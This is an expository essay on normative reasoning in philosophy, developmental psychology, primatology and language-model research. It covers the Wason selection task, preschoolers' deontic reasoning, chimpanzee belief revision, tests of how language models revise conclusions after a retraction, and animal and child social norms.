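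The standard objection is the *amoralist*, a person who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong, reasons about it as well as anyone, and doesn't care. If such a person is possible, someone can have the concept of wrongness without the motivation. R. M. Hare replied that people like this may use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean only what others call wrong, as an anthropologist does when reporting islanders' moral views. But this looks like begging the question if the only evidence that they use the word this way is that they are unmoved.

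A better reply is that the amoralist is indifferent to *moral* requirements, while Gibbard and Wedgwood are concerned with what one ought to do all things considered. The amoralist who steals presumably thinks that stealing is, all things considered, the thing to do. It is much harder to imagine someone whose plans are never affected by their own conclusions about what they ought to do, all things considered. Weakness of will is no counterexample, since a person can be disposed to act on such conclusions and sometimes fail to, just as a glass packed in foam is fragile even if it never breaks. To look for this link between conclusions and plans in a machine, an experimenter would have to let it act after reaching a conclusion and see whether a different conclusion led to a different action.

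### How adults check rules

Most of the experimental evidence about people comes from Wason's card task, in which they must find the cards that could break an "if" rule. A deontic version might use the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card stands for a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old and can ignore the 22-year-old.

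Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and compared the four selections that researchers usually report. The correct pair made up 19 per cent of these selections for abstract rules, 29 per cent for everyday factual rules and 64 per cent for deontic ones. So familiar subject matter helps a little, and deontic rules help much more.

Some deontic tasks leave out the familiar content. One uses the rule "If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P". Beller and Bender (2012), in *Competent Deontic Reasoning*, cite a solution rate of 58.4 per cent for such abstract tasks, compared with 73.8 per cent for concrete ones like the drinking rule. They attributed part of the difference to unclear wording. Performance improved when they rewrote the abstract task to ask plainly for people who violate the rule.

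Evolutionary psychologists have attributed the deontic advantage to a mental mechanism for catching cheats, an interpretation that *A cheater-detection module* disputes. A simpler explanation is that people are solving different problems in the two versions. In the original task they have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the drinking task they assume that the rule is in force and look for offenders, such as a 16-year-old with a beer, who break the rule without showing that it is false. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that people are better at the *same* reasoning when it concerns norms.

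### Three- and four-year-olds

In *Evidence of deontic reasoning in 3- and 4-year-old children*, Denise Cummins (1996) studied this difference with a task simple enough for three-year-olds. Children saw identical rubber mice, some inside a toy house and some in its backyard. Some of the mice squeaked when squeezed. The experimenter told one group that a cat chases squeaky mice, so the Queen Mouse had made a rule: "All squeaky mice must stay in the house." The experimenter then asked these children which mice they should check to make sure nobody was disobeying. The other group heard the experimenter say "All the squeaky mice are in the house", and had to find out whether this was a trick.

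Both groups needed to check the mice in the backyard, because a squeaky mouse there would make the "are" statement false or break the "must" rule. Among three-year-olds, 68 per cent of those given the "must" rule chose the backyard, compared with 32 per cent of those given the "are" statement. Among four-year-olds, the figures were 85 and 35 per cent.

The children who heard the rule may have been worried about the cat, so Cummins put the cat into both stories in a second experiment. The results were similar. At age three, the success rate was 62 per cent with "must" and 37 per cent in the other condition, and at age four the rates were 80 and 30 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the three-year-olds' success with "must" is modest, and the contrast between the two conditions is stronger evidence. In a companion paper, *Evidence for the Innateness of Deontic Reasoning*, Cummins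 (1996) argued that the distinction between the two kinds of rule is innate.

Paul Harris and María Núñez published a different test in the same year. They told three- and four-year-olds a rule, for example that a girl must wear her apron if she paints, and showed them four pictures of the girl painting or not painting, with or without the apron. Most children could pick out the picture in which she was being naughty. They did worse when the story presented the same condition as a description of what she does instead of a rule. Nakamichi, in *Young Children's Conditional Reasoning on the Four-Cards Selection task*, used this method with 87 children aged three to five, and also found that they did better when a mother laid down the rule than when the child in the story stated it.

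Preschoolers' success with deontic rules may depend more on the presence of an authority figure, such as a mother, than on the word "must". *Deontic and epistemic reasoning in children* (2011) reports replicating Cummins's result with four-year-olds but not three-year-olds, and Harris and Núñez's result at both ages. But when the experimenters removed the authority figure from the stories, preschoolers no longer did better with deontic rules. Seven-year-olds and adults still did, at least on the task with the mice. The groups were small, and only 16 four-year-olds did the crucial version of that task. Still, the result suggests that young children may begin by looking for someone who disobeys a person, and only later look for breaches of a rule that nobody in particular has issued. That would be a much more limited grasp of obligation than Cummins's results seem to show, although preschoolers'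 spontaneous protests at norm violations are separate evidence for a fuller one.

### Language models and the step from "must" to "may"

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five language models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. The 640 normative problems covered eleven patterns of inference, including Ross's paradox and two involving free choice. Another 480 problems repeated the other eight patterns with *epistemic* words, which concern what is known or possible. For instance, "It is certain that" replaced "It is obligatory to", and "It is possible that" replaced "It is permitted to".

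On the eight patterns that the normative and epistemic problems share, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored about three percentage points lower with norms when the prompt contained no worked examples. Another model scored the same on both kinds of problem, and a third did slightly better with norms. Over the full set of problems the models did worse with norms, and GPT-4o got 84 per cent of the normative problems right and 94 per cent of the epistemic ones. That comparison is unfair because the normative problems include the paradoxes, which have no epistemic counterparts. The table gives the percentages of correct answers without worked examples.

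| Model | Normative, all 11 patterns | Normative, 8 shared patterns | Epistemic, same 8 patterns | From "must" to "may" | From "not may" to "not must" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 56.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 87.1 | 84.8 | 38.3 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 38.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 93.3 |

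Most surprisingly, every model was worse at inferring "permitted" from "obligatory" than at inferring "not obligatory" from "not permitted" (last two columns), although the two inferences are logically equivalent. GPT-4o always accepted the second inference but accepted the first only 57 per cent of the time.

The wording of the problems explains some of this. One of the five phrases for permission was "You can choose to", and GPT-4o answered that people who must look after their health cannot choose to do so, because a requirement leaves no choice. That is a correct reading of the English, since "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to, whereas PA means only that A isn't forbidden. If the five phrases were equally common, this one would account for at most 20 of the 43 points that GPT-4o lost. Its score rose to 82 per cent when the prompt included a worked example of each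 pattern, so many of the other errors were easy to correct. GPT-4o was also inconsistent with epistemic words, scoring 92 per cent on the step from "certain" to "possible" but 75 per cent on the contrapositive.

For the paradoxes, Ozeki and colleagues took ordinary judgement as the standard. The models mostly accepted free choice, as people do, but they also tended to accept Ross's inference and the step from "You may eat cake" to "You may eat cake or cookies". They therefore did not consistently follow either the logic or ordinary judgement. A model that accepts both free choice and the step about cookies accepts everything needed to derive permission to burn the house down. GPT-4o rejected only 40 per cent of the Ross inferences when it had to answer at once, but all of them when prompted to think step by step. It also rejected all of them after seeing worked examples, but this is less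 impressive because one example was Ross's own letter with the answer supplied.

Subject matter also affected the answers, as it does in people. On the ten patterns that allow the comparison, GPT-4o scored 94 per cent when the sentences agreed with common sense and 77 per cent when they conflicted with it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". A model that fully separated the logic of "obligatory" from beliefs about what is obligatory would not show this difference. In a second task, with two premises, GPT-4o scored 78 per cent on problems about norms and 63 per cent on problems with epistemic words. In one of the problems about norms, the premises are that Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student and that she is not a first-year student. The conclusion that she is not required to submit them doesn't follow, because she may have to submit them for another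 reason.

All five models date from 2024, and later ones are much stronger. There appear to be no published results on these inference patterns for models released in 2026. The nearest recent evidence is in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on Wason's task. All nine did better with deontic rules than with descriptive ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved every deontic problem and 70 per cent of the descriptive ones, while the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, solved 17.5 per cent of the deontic problems and 12.5 per cent of the descriptive ones.

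The parallel with people is inexact. The descriptive rules linked unrelated things, such as odd numbers and capital letters, while the deontic rules were often sensible, such as a rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. Familiar content may therefore explain some of the advantage on deontic rules. Some models also relied on matching words in the rule to those on the cards. In deontic problems where neither half of the rule contained "not", gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could reveal a violation 55 per cent of the time. It did so 95 per cent of the time when "not" appeared only in the second half, so that the card showed something mentioned in the rule.

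Applying a real body of rules takes much more than knowing what "must" implies. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in which a model has to apply statutes and policies, including US immigration rules, to the facts of a case. The best score on the hardest numerical problems was 44.4 per cent. A model can fail such a problem by misreading a statute, overlooking a fact or making an arithmetic error, so a low score is poor evidence that it misunderstands obligation.

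## Judging whether evidence is good evidence

"Ought" applies to beliefs as well as actions. If a person at a window hears pattering and thinks it is raining, she ought to stop relying on the sound once she finds that it comes from a sprinkler. She can show that she has stopped without speaking, by leaving her umbrella at home. Psychologists can therefore look for the same ability in animals and toddlers, who could not pass a written test of deontic logic.

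### Why undermining defeaters make a good test

A creature can handle an overriding defeater without keeping any record of why it held its beliefs. A child who believes a toy is in the red box and then finds the box empty can replace her old belief with what she has just learned, whether she had seen the toy go in or her brother had told her it was there.

The sprinkler provides no such replacement. It should lower the person's confidence in rain only if that confidence came from the sound rather than, say, a weather forecast. The right response therefore depends on what the belief was based on. A creature that responds correctly seems to keep track of its grounds for a belief and judge that one of them is bad, which is close to what philosophers such as Korsgaard mean by treating a reason as a reason.

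Melis and Blakey use *reflection* to mean thinking about one's reasons or evidence, which is different from thinking hard. They give the example of a puzzle that asks what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place. Most people want to say first and need a moment to see that the answer is second. But all their thoughts are about runners, and they need not consider how well their reasons support an answer.

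A creature without language might still learn to reflect in this sense. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, imagine a new colleague who promises to come to meetings, join you for lunch and send documents, and often does none of it. Each failure overrides one belief, and together the failures support the conclusion that this person is unreliable, which undermines the next promise before it is tested. If toddlers can take this step before they can explain their beliefs, reflection grows out of simpler abilities, and it is harder to argue that reflective minds differ in kind from all others.

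### Chimpanzees and conflicting clues

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested chimpanzees that had to find food in boxes. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, they ran five experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, with 15 to 23 animals in each.

In Experiment 1, a chimpanzee received a clue about one of two boxes and chose a box, then received a clue about the other box and chose again. The weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook the box, and the strong clue was a view inside through a glass pane. The rattle came first in half of the design and second in the other half. On some extra trials the chimpanzee got only one clue and one choice, so it could never tell whether its first choice would be final.

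The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first. A 2026 conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, reports χ² = 14.03 in Experiment 1 and 20.52 in Experiment 2 for 15 animals, with p < 0.001 in both. If the order of the clues made no difference, results this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand repetitions. These numbers measure confidence that there is an effect, not its size. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that rational choices were two or three times as frequent as the others.

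Two simple strategies do not fit this result. An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch equally often in both orders, and one that always stuck to its first choice would never switch.

Schleihauf and her colleagues compared the choices with a formal model of rational belief revision, which Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes as Bayesian. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what such a model predicts. Let the strength of a clue be how many times likelier the clue is if the food is in that box than if it is in the other one. Say a rattle has strength 3 and a view of food has strength 20. If the boxes start out level, then

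odds on left against right = strength of the left clue / strength of the right clue.

If the chimpanzee first hears a rattle on the left, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the left box. Seeing food on the right then changes them to 3 to 20, so it should switch. If it first sees food on the left, the odds on the left box start at 20 to 1 and fall to 20 to 3 after a rattle on the right, so it should stay. Either way, it ends up about 87 per cent confident in the box where it saw food, so in this model the order of the clues affects only whether it has to switch.

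In Experiment 2, sound became the strong clue, in the form of a rattling plastic capsule full of peanuts, and the weak clue was traces of food behind a box. The chimpanzees again followed the stronger clue. Schleihauf and her colleagues conclude that the animals "weighed the relative strength of evidence" and did not give each type a fixed value. These two experiments alone don't establish this conclusion, because an animal that always ranked sights above sounds and sounds above traces would have made the same choices.

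Experiment 3 tested whether the chimpanzees reacted only to the most striking clue and forgot the rest. They saw three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none, and the experimenter then removed the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue about 80 per cent of the time, according to My Modern Met's *Research Shows Chimps Can Revise Their Choices Based on Evidence*, so they had evidently kept that clue in mind.

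In Experiment 4, the experimenter either repeated a clue by shaking the same box again or gave the chimpanzees a new one by dropping a second piece of food into the box so that they heard it land. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often after the new clue. A creature that merely counted noises would have treated the second shake as extra support. The result is slightly ambiguous, since a box with two pieces of food is also a better prize.

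### The picture and the stone

Experiment 5 introduced the defeaters. In the visual version, a chimpanzee chose a box after seeing food in it through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, which explained what the chimpanzee had seen. In the control condition, the screen was transparent, so the chimpanzee still had good evidence that the box contained food. In the auditory version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not.

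According to the conference abstract, the 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often after a defeater than in the control conditions (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001). The effect showed no sign of differing between sights and sounds (χ² = 0.11, p = 0.743). Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the chimpanzees' response to defeaters was the most surprising of the five results and that nobody had really expected it.

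The stone may do more than undermine the evidence from the rattle. In the simplified model, it reduces the rattle's strength from 3 to 1, so the evidence for the two boxes is equal. If nothing else favours the other box, a chimpanzee that treats the stone only as a reason to discount the rattle should choose at random. But a chimpanzee might also reason that a box with a stone in it has no food in it. The stone would then be an overriding defeater, like the empty red box, and the chimpanzee should nearly always switch. Either chimpanzee would switch more often after a stone than after a leaf, so comparing the two conditions does not show which way a chimpanzee is reasoning.

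A cleaner test would leave the contents of the boxes alone. Suppose some chimpanzees choose the left box because it rattled, and others choose it because they saw crumbs beside it. Both groups then discover that the experimenter has a rattling device hidden in his sleeve. Only the chimpanzees that relied on the sound should lose confidence. An animal that remembered how likely each box was to hold food, but not why, could not respond selectively.

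### Rechecking after a contradiction

Evidence can also conflict without either side being clearly stronger, and then the sensible response is to look again. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues, 2022) tested 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds on this problem. Each subject saw two rewards through windows in two boxes and chose the one that looked bigger. The experimenter then turned the boxes 90 degrees to show the rewards through a second pair of windows. On some trials, lenses in these windows made the other reward look bigger. Before choosing again, the subject could peek into the boxes from above.

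Apes and five-year-olds peeked more often when the two views conflicted than when they agreed, while three-year-olds did not. (The difference between the groups was not statistically significant within this study, and the case for it depends partly on a comparison with the next one.)

O'Madagain and colleagues recorded where subjects looked first, to check whether they had forgotten the old view and considered only the newest one. After a conflict, subjects were more likely to begin with the box that the new view did *not* favour, which is hard to explain unless they still had their earlier belief in mind. Even so, the conflict was between two pieces of first-order evidence. The subjects learned that something was wrong but received no information about which view was misleading or why.

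The second study replaced the conflicting view with a partner who disagreed. The subject watched the experimenter put a reward into one box. The partner then looked inside the boxes, saw a reward in the other one because of a hidden trick, and chose it. Both three-year-olds and five-year-olds peeked more often after such a disagreement, but the 17 apes appeared to ignore it.

The apes had noticed what their partners were doing. In a follow-up test, when the apes had no information of their own, they followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for the children. But a partner's disagreement did not make them doubt what they had seen. In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022), Michael Tomasello, who also worked on the study, proposes a theory that would explain this. On his account, apes register what others see and know, but do not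 compare another's perspective with their own and with the facts. If so, an ape could know which box its partner favours without noticing that one of them must be wrong.

The 2026 conference abstract describes a social experiment, separate from the five in *Science*, that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Twenty-two chimpanzees each chose a box, and a competitor then chose the opposite one. Each choice was made either with or without evidence. The subjects could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when they could not see the evidence itself. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (z = 2.02, p = 0.043).

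This is weak support for the claim that chimpanzees weigh other individuals' evidence. The p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the comparison changes two things at once. A chimpanzee that ignored its competitor, but gave up guesses more readily than well-supported beliefs, would produce the same difference. The finding is also compatible with the earlier one because O'Madagain's apes had seen the food go into the box and so had good evidence of their own.

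### Unreliable informants

An unreliable person provides better undermining defeaters than a stone does, because a person's unreliability tells you nothing about what is in any particular box. Blakey and colleagues used an unreliable person in a task for 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. The subjects watched two people indicate which of two screens had a reward behind it. One person was always right, and the other was right only half the time. Each person used three actions in turn: crouching, lifting something and making a sound.

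The crucial test came when the informants switched from crouching to lifting. A subject that had only stopped trusting the unreliable person's crouching would have to learn about lifting from scratch. But if the subject had concluded the *person* was unreliable, it should be suspicious of their lifting at once and continue to trust the other informant's.

The children, dogs and pigs did not make this distinction. They followed both informants about equally, and followed both less often in later trials. They may have decided that neither informant was worth trusting, which would count as responding to an undermining defeater, though an inaccurate one. Or they may have become less sure what to do.

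A version for adults helps check whether the task was too hard. In *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025) showed 120 university students videos of similar informants. Half received strong feedback, meaning that after a wrong choice they saw a black cross and then the reward appeared at the other screen. The rest received weak feedback, meaning that nothing happened after a wrong choice.

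Adults followed the unreliable informant less, starting after only two or three misleading trials. With strong feedback, their odds of following the reliable informant were about ten times their odds of following the unreliable one. With weak feedback, the ratio was between three and four. When the two informants later appeared side by side and contradicted each other, only the strong-feedback group consistently preferred the reliable one.

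If university students can miss which informant to trust because nobody marks their mistakes clearly, a two-year-old who misses it may lack information rather than the ability to reflect. The adults also followed both informants less as the actions changed, so the decline in the toddlers and animals is poor evidence that they had judged anyone unreliable.

Blakey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Schleihauf's group in which slightly older children, aged four and five, were more likely to give up a belief when an adult told them that their reason for it was no good. Children begin to explain their beliefs at around that age, so the study leaves open whether reflection comes before the ability to talk about reasons.

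### Whether selective revision requires reflection

Engelmann told Scientific American, in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that the chimpanzees' behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. The best case for his view rests on all five experiments together. A separate rule of thumb, such as "prefer sights to sounds" or "avoid boxes with stones in them", might explain each result. But the chimpanzees also remembered weaker clues, discounted repetition and gave up clues that turned out to be misleading, whether seen or heard. One ability to judge how well a clue supports a conclusion would explain all of this. Engelmann (2025) concludes that chimpanzees explicitly represent the "evidential relation", which he defines as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis.

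Christopher Krupenye, an animal-cognition researcher who was not part of the team, agrees that the animals reflect but takes no position on what their thoughts contain. Without language, they might think in pictures.

Critics of earlier work on animal metacognition, or thinking about thinking, have proposed several explanations that don't involve reflection. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews them. Animals may learn by association which responses bring rewards. They may also look for more information because ignorance makes them curious or anxious, without knowing that they are ignorant. The psychologist Josef Perner stresses that it is generally difficult to distinguish an animal that is merely uncertain from one that knows it is uncertain.

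Another suggestion is that an animal imagines the food in only one location, and imagines a different one if the first proves wrong. This fits badly with Experiment 3 and with a betting task. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose a cup and could then exchange it for a smaller but certain reward. They did so more often when they had not seen where the food went, so they seem to treat their guesses as possibly wrong.

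In the most serious rival explanation that doesn't involve reflection, chimpanzees are still quite intelligent. Suppose a chimpanzee has a mental model in which either food or a stone can make a box rattle. It hears a rattle and expects food. It then sees a stone, which accounts for the noise, and its expectation of food returns to what it was before the rattle. The chimpanzee has thought about boxes, food, stones and noises, but not about whether a clue is good evidence.

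A short computer program could do the same. The calculation that took the chance of rain from 20 per cent to 82 and back to 20 contains quantities for rain and for sounds, but none for the quality of evidence. With suitable numbers, the program would also pass the other experiments. In Experiment 3, it would keep a probability for every box. In Experiment 4, it would give little weight to a second shake, because whatever made the first rattle would probably also make the second. So the fact that chimpanzees match a Bayesian model of belief revision does not by itself show that they reflect.

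The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Engelmann's "evidential relation" is a causal connection, and on the unreflective account chimpanzees also represent causal connections. They disagree about whether a chimpanzee that understands that food makes boxes rattle thereby understands that a rattle is a *reason to believe* there is food. By Melis and Monsó's standard, the chimpanzee has to identify the rattle as evidence and judge it likely to mislead. Schleihauf's experiments are strong evidence of flexible causal reasoning, but they do not yet show that chimpanzees meet this standard.

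An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by using a signal that means only that a clue is worthless. For example, a blue card might appear next to a clue whenever that clue is no better than chance. During training, the worthless clues would have nothing else in common. They could include a picture of food, a rattle from a hidden speaker, and randomly scattered crumbs. The chimpanzee would then get a new kind of clue, such as a smell, with the blue card beside it.

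An animal that can judge clues as good or bad should discount the smell the first time, whereas one that has only learned what pictures, speakers and scattered crumbs do has learned nothing it can apply to smells. The experimenter would also have to put the blue card next to a box with no clue. A chimpanzee that had merely learned to avoid blue cards would avoid that box, but one that understood the signal would have no reason to.

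A sceptic could reply that a chimpanzee that passed had only added the reliability of clues to its model of the world. But reliability determines how much a clue should affect a conclusion, and representing that is close to what Melis and Monsó require. The sceptic would then have to argue, as Brandom does, that a creature can grasp reasons only if it takes part in the practice of asking for and giving them.

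### Language models after a retraction

An experimenter testing a language model doesn't need the card and can tell the model directly that a piece of evidence no longer counts. Park, Lim and Choi did this with ten models whose weights anyone can download in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026). In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. For instance, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. Every model chose correctly at this stage. The user then withdrew the statement that B has priority and asked again.

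B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other cases a different candidate had the highest score, so the answer had to change. The models were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer had to change, but only 46.7 per cent when it had to stay the same. Choosing at random among three candidates would give 33 per cent.

Many of the models thus seem to have treated an undermining defeater as an overriding one. Losing a reason to choose B is not a reason to reject B, just as the sprinkler is not evidence of dry weather. In some of the written explanations, the model made this mistake by dropping a candidate that had lost priority and comparing only the other two.

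Park and colleagues also adapted three existing sets of problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers before and after the retraction, both when the models answered immediately and when they first wrote out brief reasoning.

| Task | Before retraction | Should keep answer, at once | Should change answer, at once | Should keep answer, with reasoning | Should change answer, with reasoning |
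|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Keeping track of a story (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

Written reasoning helped most with keeping a correct answer, which the models had been worst at. The candidate task is the most informative because the models had no trouble with it beforehand. On the logic problems they often went wrong before anything was withdrawn, so some of the later errors may be unrelated to belief revision. On the story task the models did slightly worse when they had to change an answer than when they had to keep it, so the bias towards changing isn't universal.

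A user who retracts a statement and repeats the question may also seem to want a different answer, and language models sometimes change their answers even when a user challenges them without giving a reason. Park and colleagues tried to counteract this in five of the models. On the candidate task, an instruction to examine the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points in the cases where the answer should stay the same. But a general reminder to be accurate raised it by 7.0 points, so little of the improvement came from directing attention to the evidence.

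Further training on one task substantially improved the models' answers on that task, but improved their answers on other tasks only modestly and unevenly. If the models had learned in general what it means for a belief to lose one of its supports, the improvement should have carried over more easily, so they had probably learned something narrower.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found nearly the opposite fault. They tested nine models, including proprietary ones, on generated conversations in which new evidence arrives turn by turn and every step has a formally verified answer. Nearly all the models readily accepted evidence that agreed with their current conclusion and resisted evidence against it. Several correctly identified an update as weakening the conclusion but failed to revise it, so in Fischer and Ravizza's terms they were receptive to the reason but not reactive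 to it.

The difference may be due to how the defeater is presented. In Park's task the user explicitly withdraws a particular statement, which invites a new answer, whereas in Sadhu's conversations the model has to work out for itself how far the new evidence counts against its conclusion. If this is right, the models are responding partly to how the update is expressed and not only to what it supports. The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, however, so testing this explanation would require presenting the same defeater in both forms.

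The leaf in the chimpanzee experiment was a new fact that should have changed nothing, and tests of language models need a similar control. Belief-R, a 2024 test that Park and colleagues discuss, comes closest because it includes some new premises that should change a conclusion and others that should not. Bryan Wilie and colleagues, who designed it, found that models good at revising their conclusions often did worse when no revision was necessary. High scores on defeaters alone can mislead, because a model that abandoned its conclusion after every new premise would get every defeater right.

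A fuller test could use the example of rain at the window. A model would be told about the pattering and conclude that it is probably raining. It should withdraw this conclusion if it is then told about the sprinkler and has no other evidence of rain. It should keep the conclusion if it is told only that the window frame is blue, or if it is told about the sprinkler but also has a reliable forecast of rain. Park's results suggest that small models would have the most trouble with the forecast case. Park's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and there appear to be no published results on all three conditions for the strongest models of late 2026.

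## Following and enforcing social norms

A person who thinks it rained can correct that belief on her own if she discovers the sprinkler. But the rule that wet umbrellas go in the stand exists only among people who treat it as a rule. Even young children hold others to such rules. Researchers disagree about whether any other animal does, and about how much enforcing a rule reveals about the enforcer's thoughts.

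### What makes a habit a norm

For Hart, a shared habit is a rule only if enough people take a special attitude to it. Attitudes are hard to observe in animals, so *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) looks instead at how members of a group treat one another. It proposes searching for *normative regularities*, each defined as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community".

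The definition has two main components. The first is a pattern of behaviour that lets an observer predict what members of the community will do. The second is that members conform at least partly because of how others react to those who conform and those who don't. Animals that gather at the only waterhole in a dry landscape show a pattern, but thirst is enough to explain it. The reactions can be negative, such as attacks or refusals to cooperate, or positive, such as acceptance into the group. They needn't be deliberate. If animals avoid a companion merely because its odd behaviour confuses them, that may still lead it to conform.

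Westra and colleagues propose two ways to look for social maintenance. Researchers can watch how bystanders treat animals that keep to a pattern or break it. They can also check whether an animal conforms more when others can see it.

This definition deliberately leaves open what the animals think, whereas Cristina Bicchieri's influential account of human norms requires certain beliefs. People follow a social norm, she argues, because they believe that others in their community both follow it and think that members *ought* to follow it. On this view, a creature that cannot think about beliefs has no social norms. Michael Tomasello's account is also demanding, because he traces obligation to *shared intentionality*, the ability to pursue something with a partner as a "we". For example, two people out for a walk together expect each other not to wander off without a word. Tomasello thinks that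 only humans extended this attitude from partners to whole groups.

Andrews (2020), in *Naïve Normativity*, objects that Bicchieri's account is too demanding even for humans. People step back when a stranger stands too close, and many of them have never formed a belief about what others believe about distance. Andrews also borrows a case from Joseph Henrich, in which a Mapuche man mixed wood ash into corn and explained only that it was the custom. He didn't know that the ash releases a nutrient that prevents a fatal disease. This case is less persuasive, because someone who doesn't know a rule's purpose can still believe that everyone thinks people ought to follow it.

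In place of Bicchieri's two beliefs, Andrews proposes four capacities, which together make up *naïve normativity*:

1. telling agents apart from other things;
2. telling members of one's own group from outsiders;
3. learning the group's traditions from others;
4. responding to behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate.

According to Andrews, there is good evidence that chimpanzees have the first three, but only preliminary evidence that they have the fourth. Most of the dispute concerns the fourth, since a sceptic can grant the others and still say that chimpanzees have only traditions.

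### Children and the puppet

Children may follow rules just to please adults, but this doesn't readily explain why a child would correct somebody else (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011). Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, therefore gave children a puppet to correct.

Their first study involved 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. An experimenter showed each child how to get a block into a gutter at the end of a board, either by pushing the block with a bat or by tilting the board. In the experimental condition, the experimenter called pushing "daxing" and treated tilting as a mistake. In the control condition, the experimenter presented both methods as equally good. A puppet called Max then arrived. He announced in the experimental condition that he was going to dax, and in the control condition only that he was going to show the child something.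 In both conditions, he then tilted the board.

Rakoczy and colleagues separated protests in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", from plain commands, such as "Take the stick!" Three-year-olds made more normative protests when tilting was a mistake than when it wasn't (t(23) = 3.32, p < 0.01). Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference (p = 0.26). When the researchers also counted commands, children protested more when tilting was a mistake, and this effect did not differ reliably between the ages.

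A second study removed an important difference between the conditions by teaching all 24 children, aged about three, the same game. In this game, called daxing, players put building blocks into holes in a wall. Max said either that he would dax too or that he would build instead, and either way he then built something with the blocks. The children made far more normative protests when he had said he would dax (t(23) = 4.73, p < 0.01). They applied the rule only to someone who had joined the game. If they had simply disliked seeing the blocks used for building, they would have objected in both cases.

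Max's announcement leaves one other possible explanation for the protests, because a child might object that he isn't doing what he said he would do. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a broader doubt, that the rules which define a game are not social norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, but hasn't been rude. Even so, the children treated an action as incorrect by a standard, which is the part of normative thought at issue here. Their protests also fit three-year-olds' modest success at finding possible rule-breakers in reasoning tasks.

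Children who had intervened more in simple warm-up tasks also protested more in the first study (r = 0.46). Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that some of the children who stayed quiet may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to mention it. Similarly, a low-ranking chimpanzee that watches a violation and does nothing may still have recognized it as a violation.

### Films of infanticide

Adult chimpanzees tolerate a great deal from infants and rarely kill them. *Chimpanzees’ Bystander Reactions to Infanticide* (Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues, 2015) tested whether chimpanzees have a norm against harming infants. A victim's anger could simply reflect the harm done to it, so the researchers studied bystanders with nothing at stake. They showed films of unfamiliar chimpanzees to 17 adults and subadults in two Swiss zoos.

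The animals first got used to a film of chimpanzees cracking nuts and walking around. Over the next six weeks, they saw each of three other films once a week, in varying order. One showed severe attacks on infants, including killings. Another showed chimpanzees hunting a colobus monkey about the size of an infant, and the third showed adults fighting or threatening one another. Each film contained three 20-second scenes, repeated six times.

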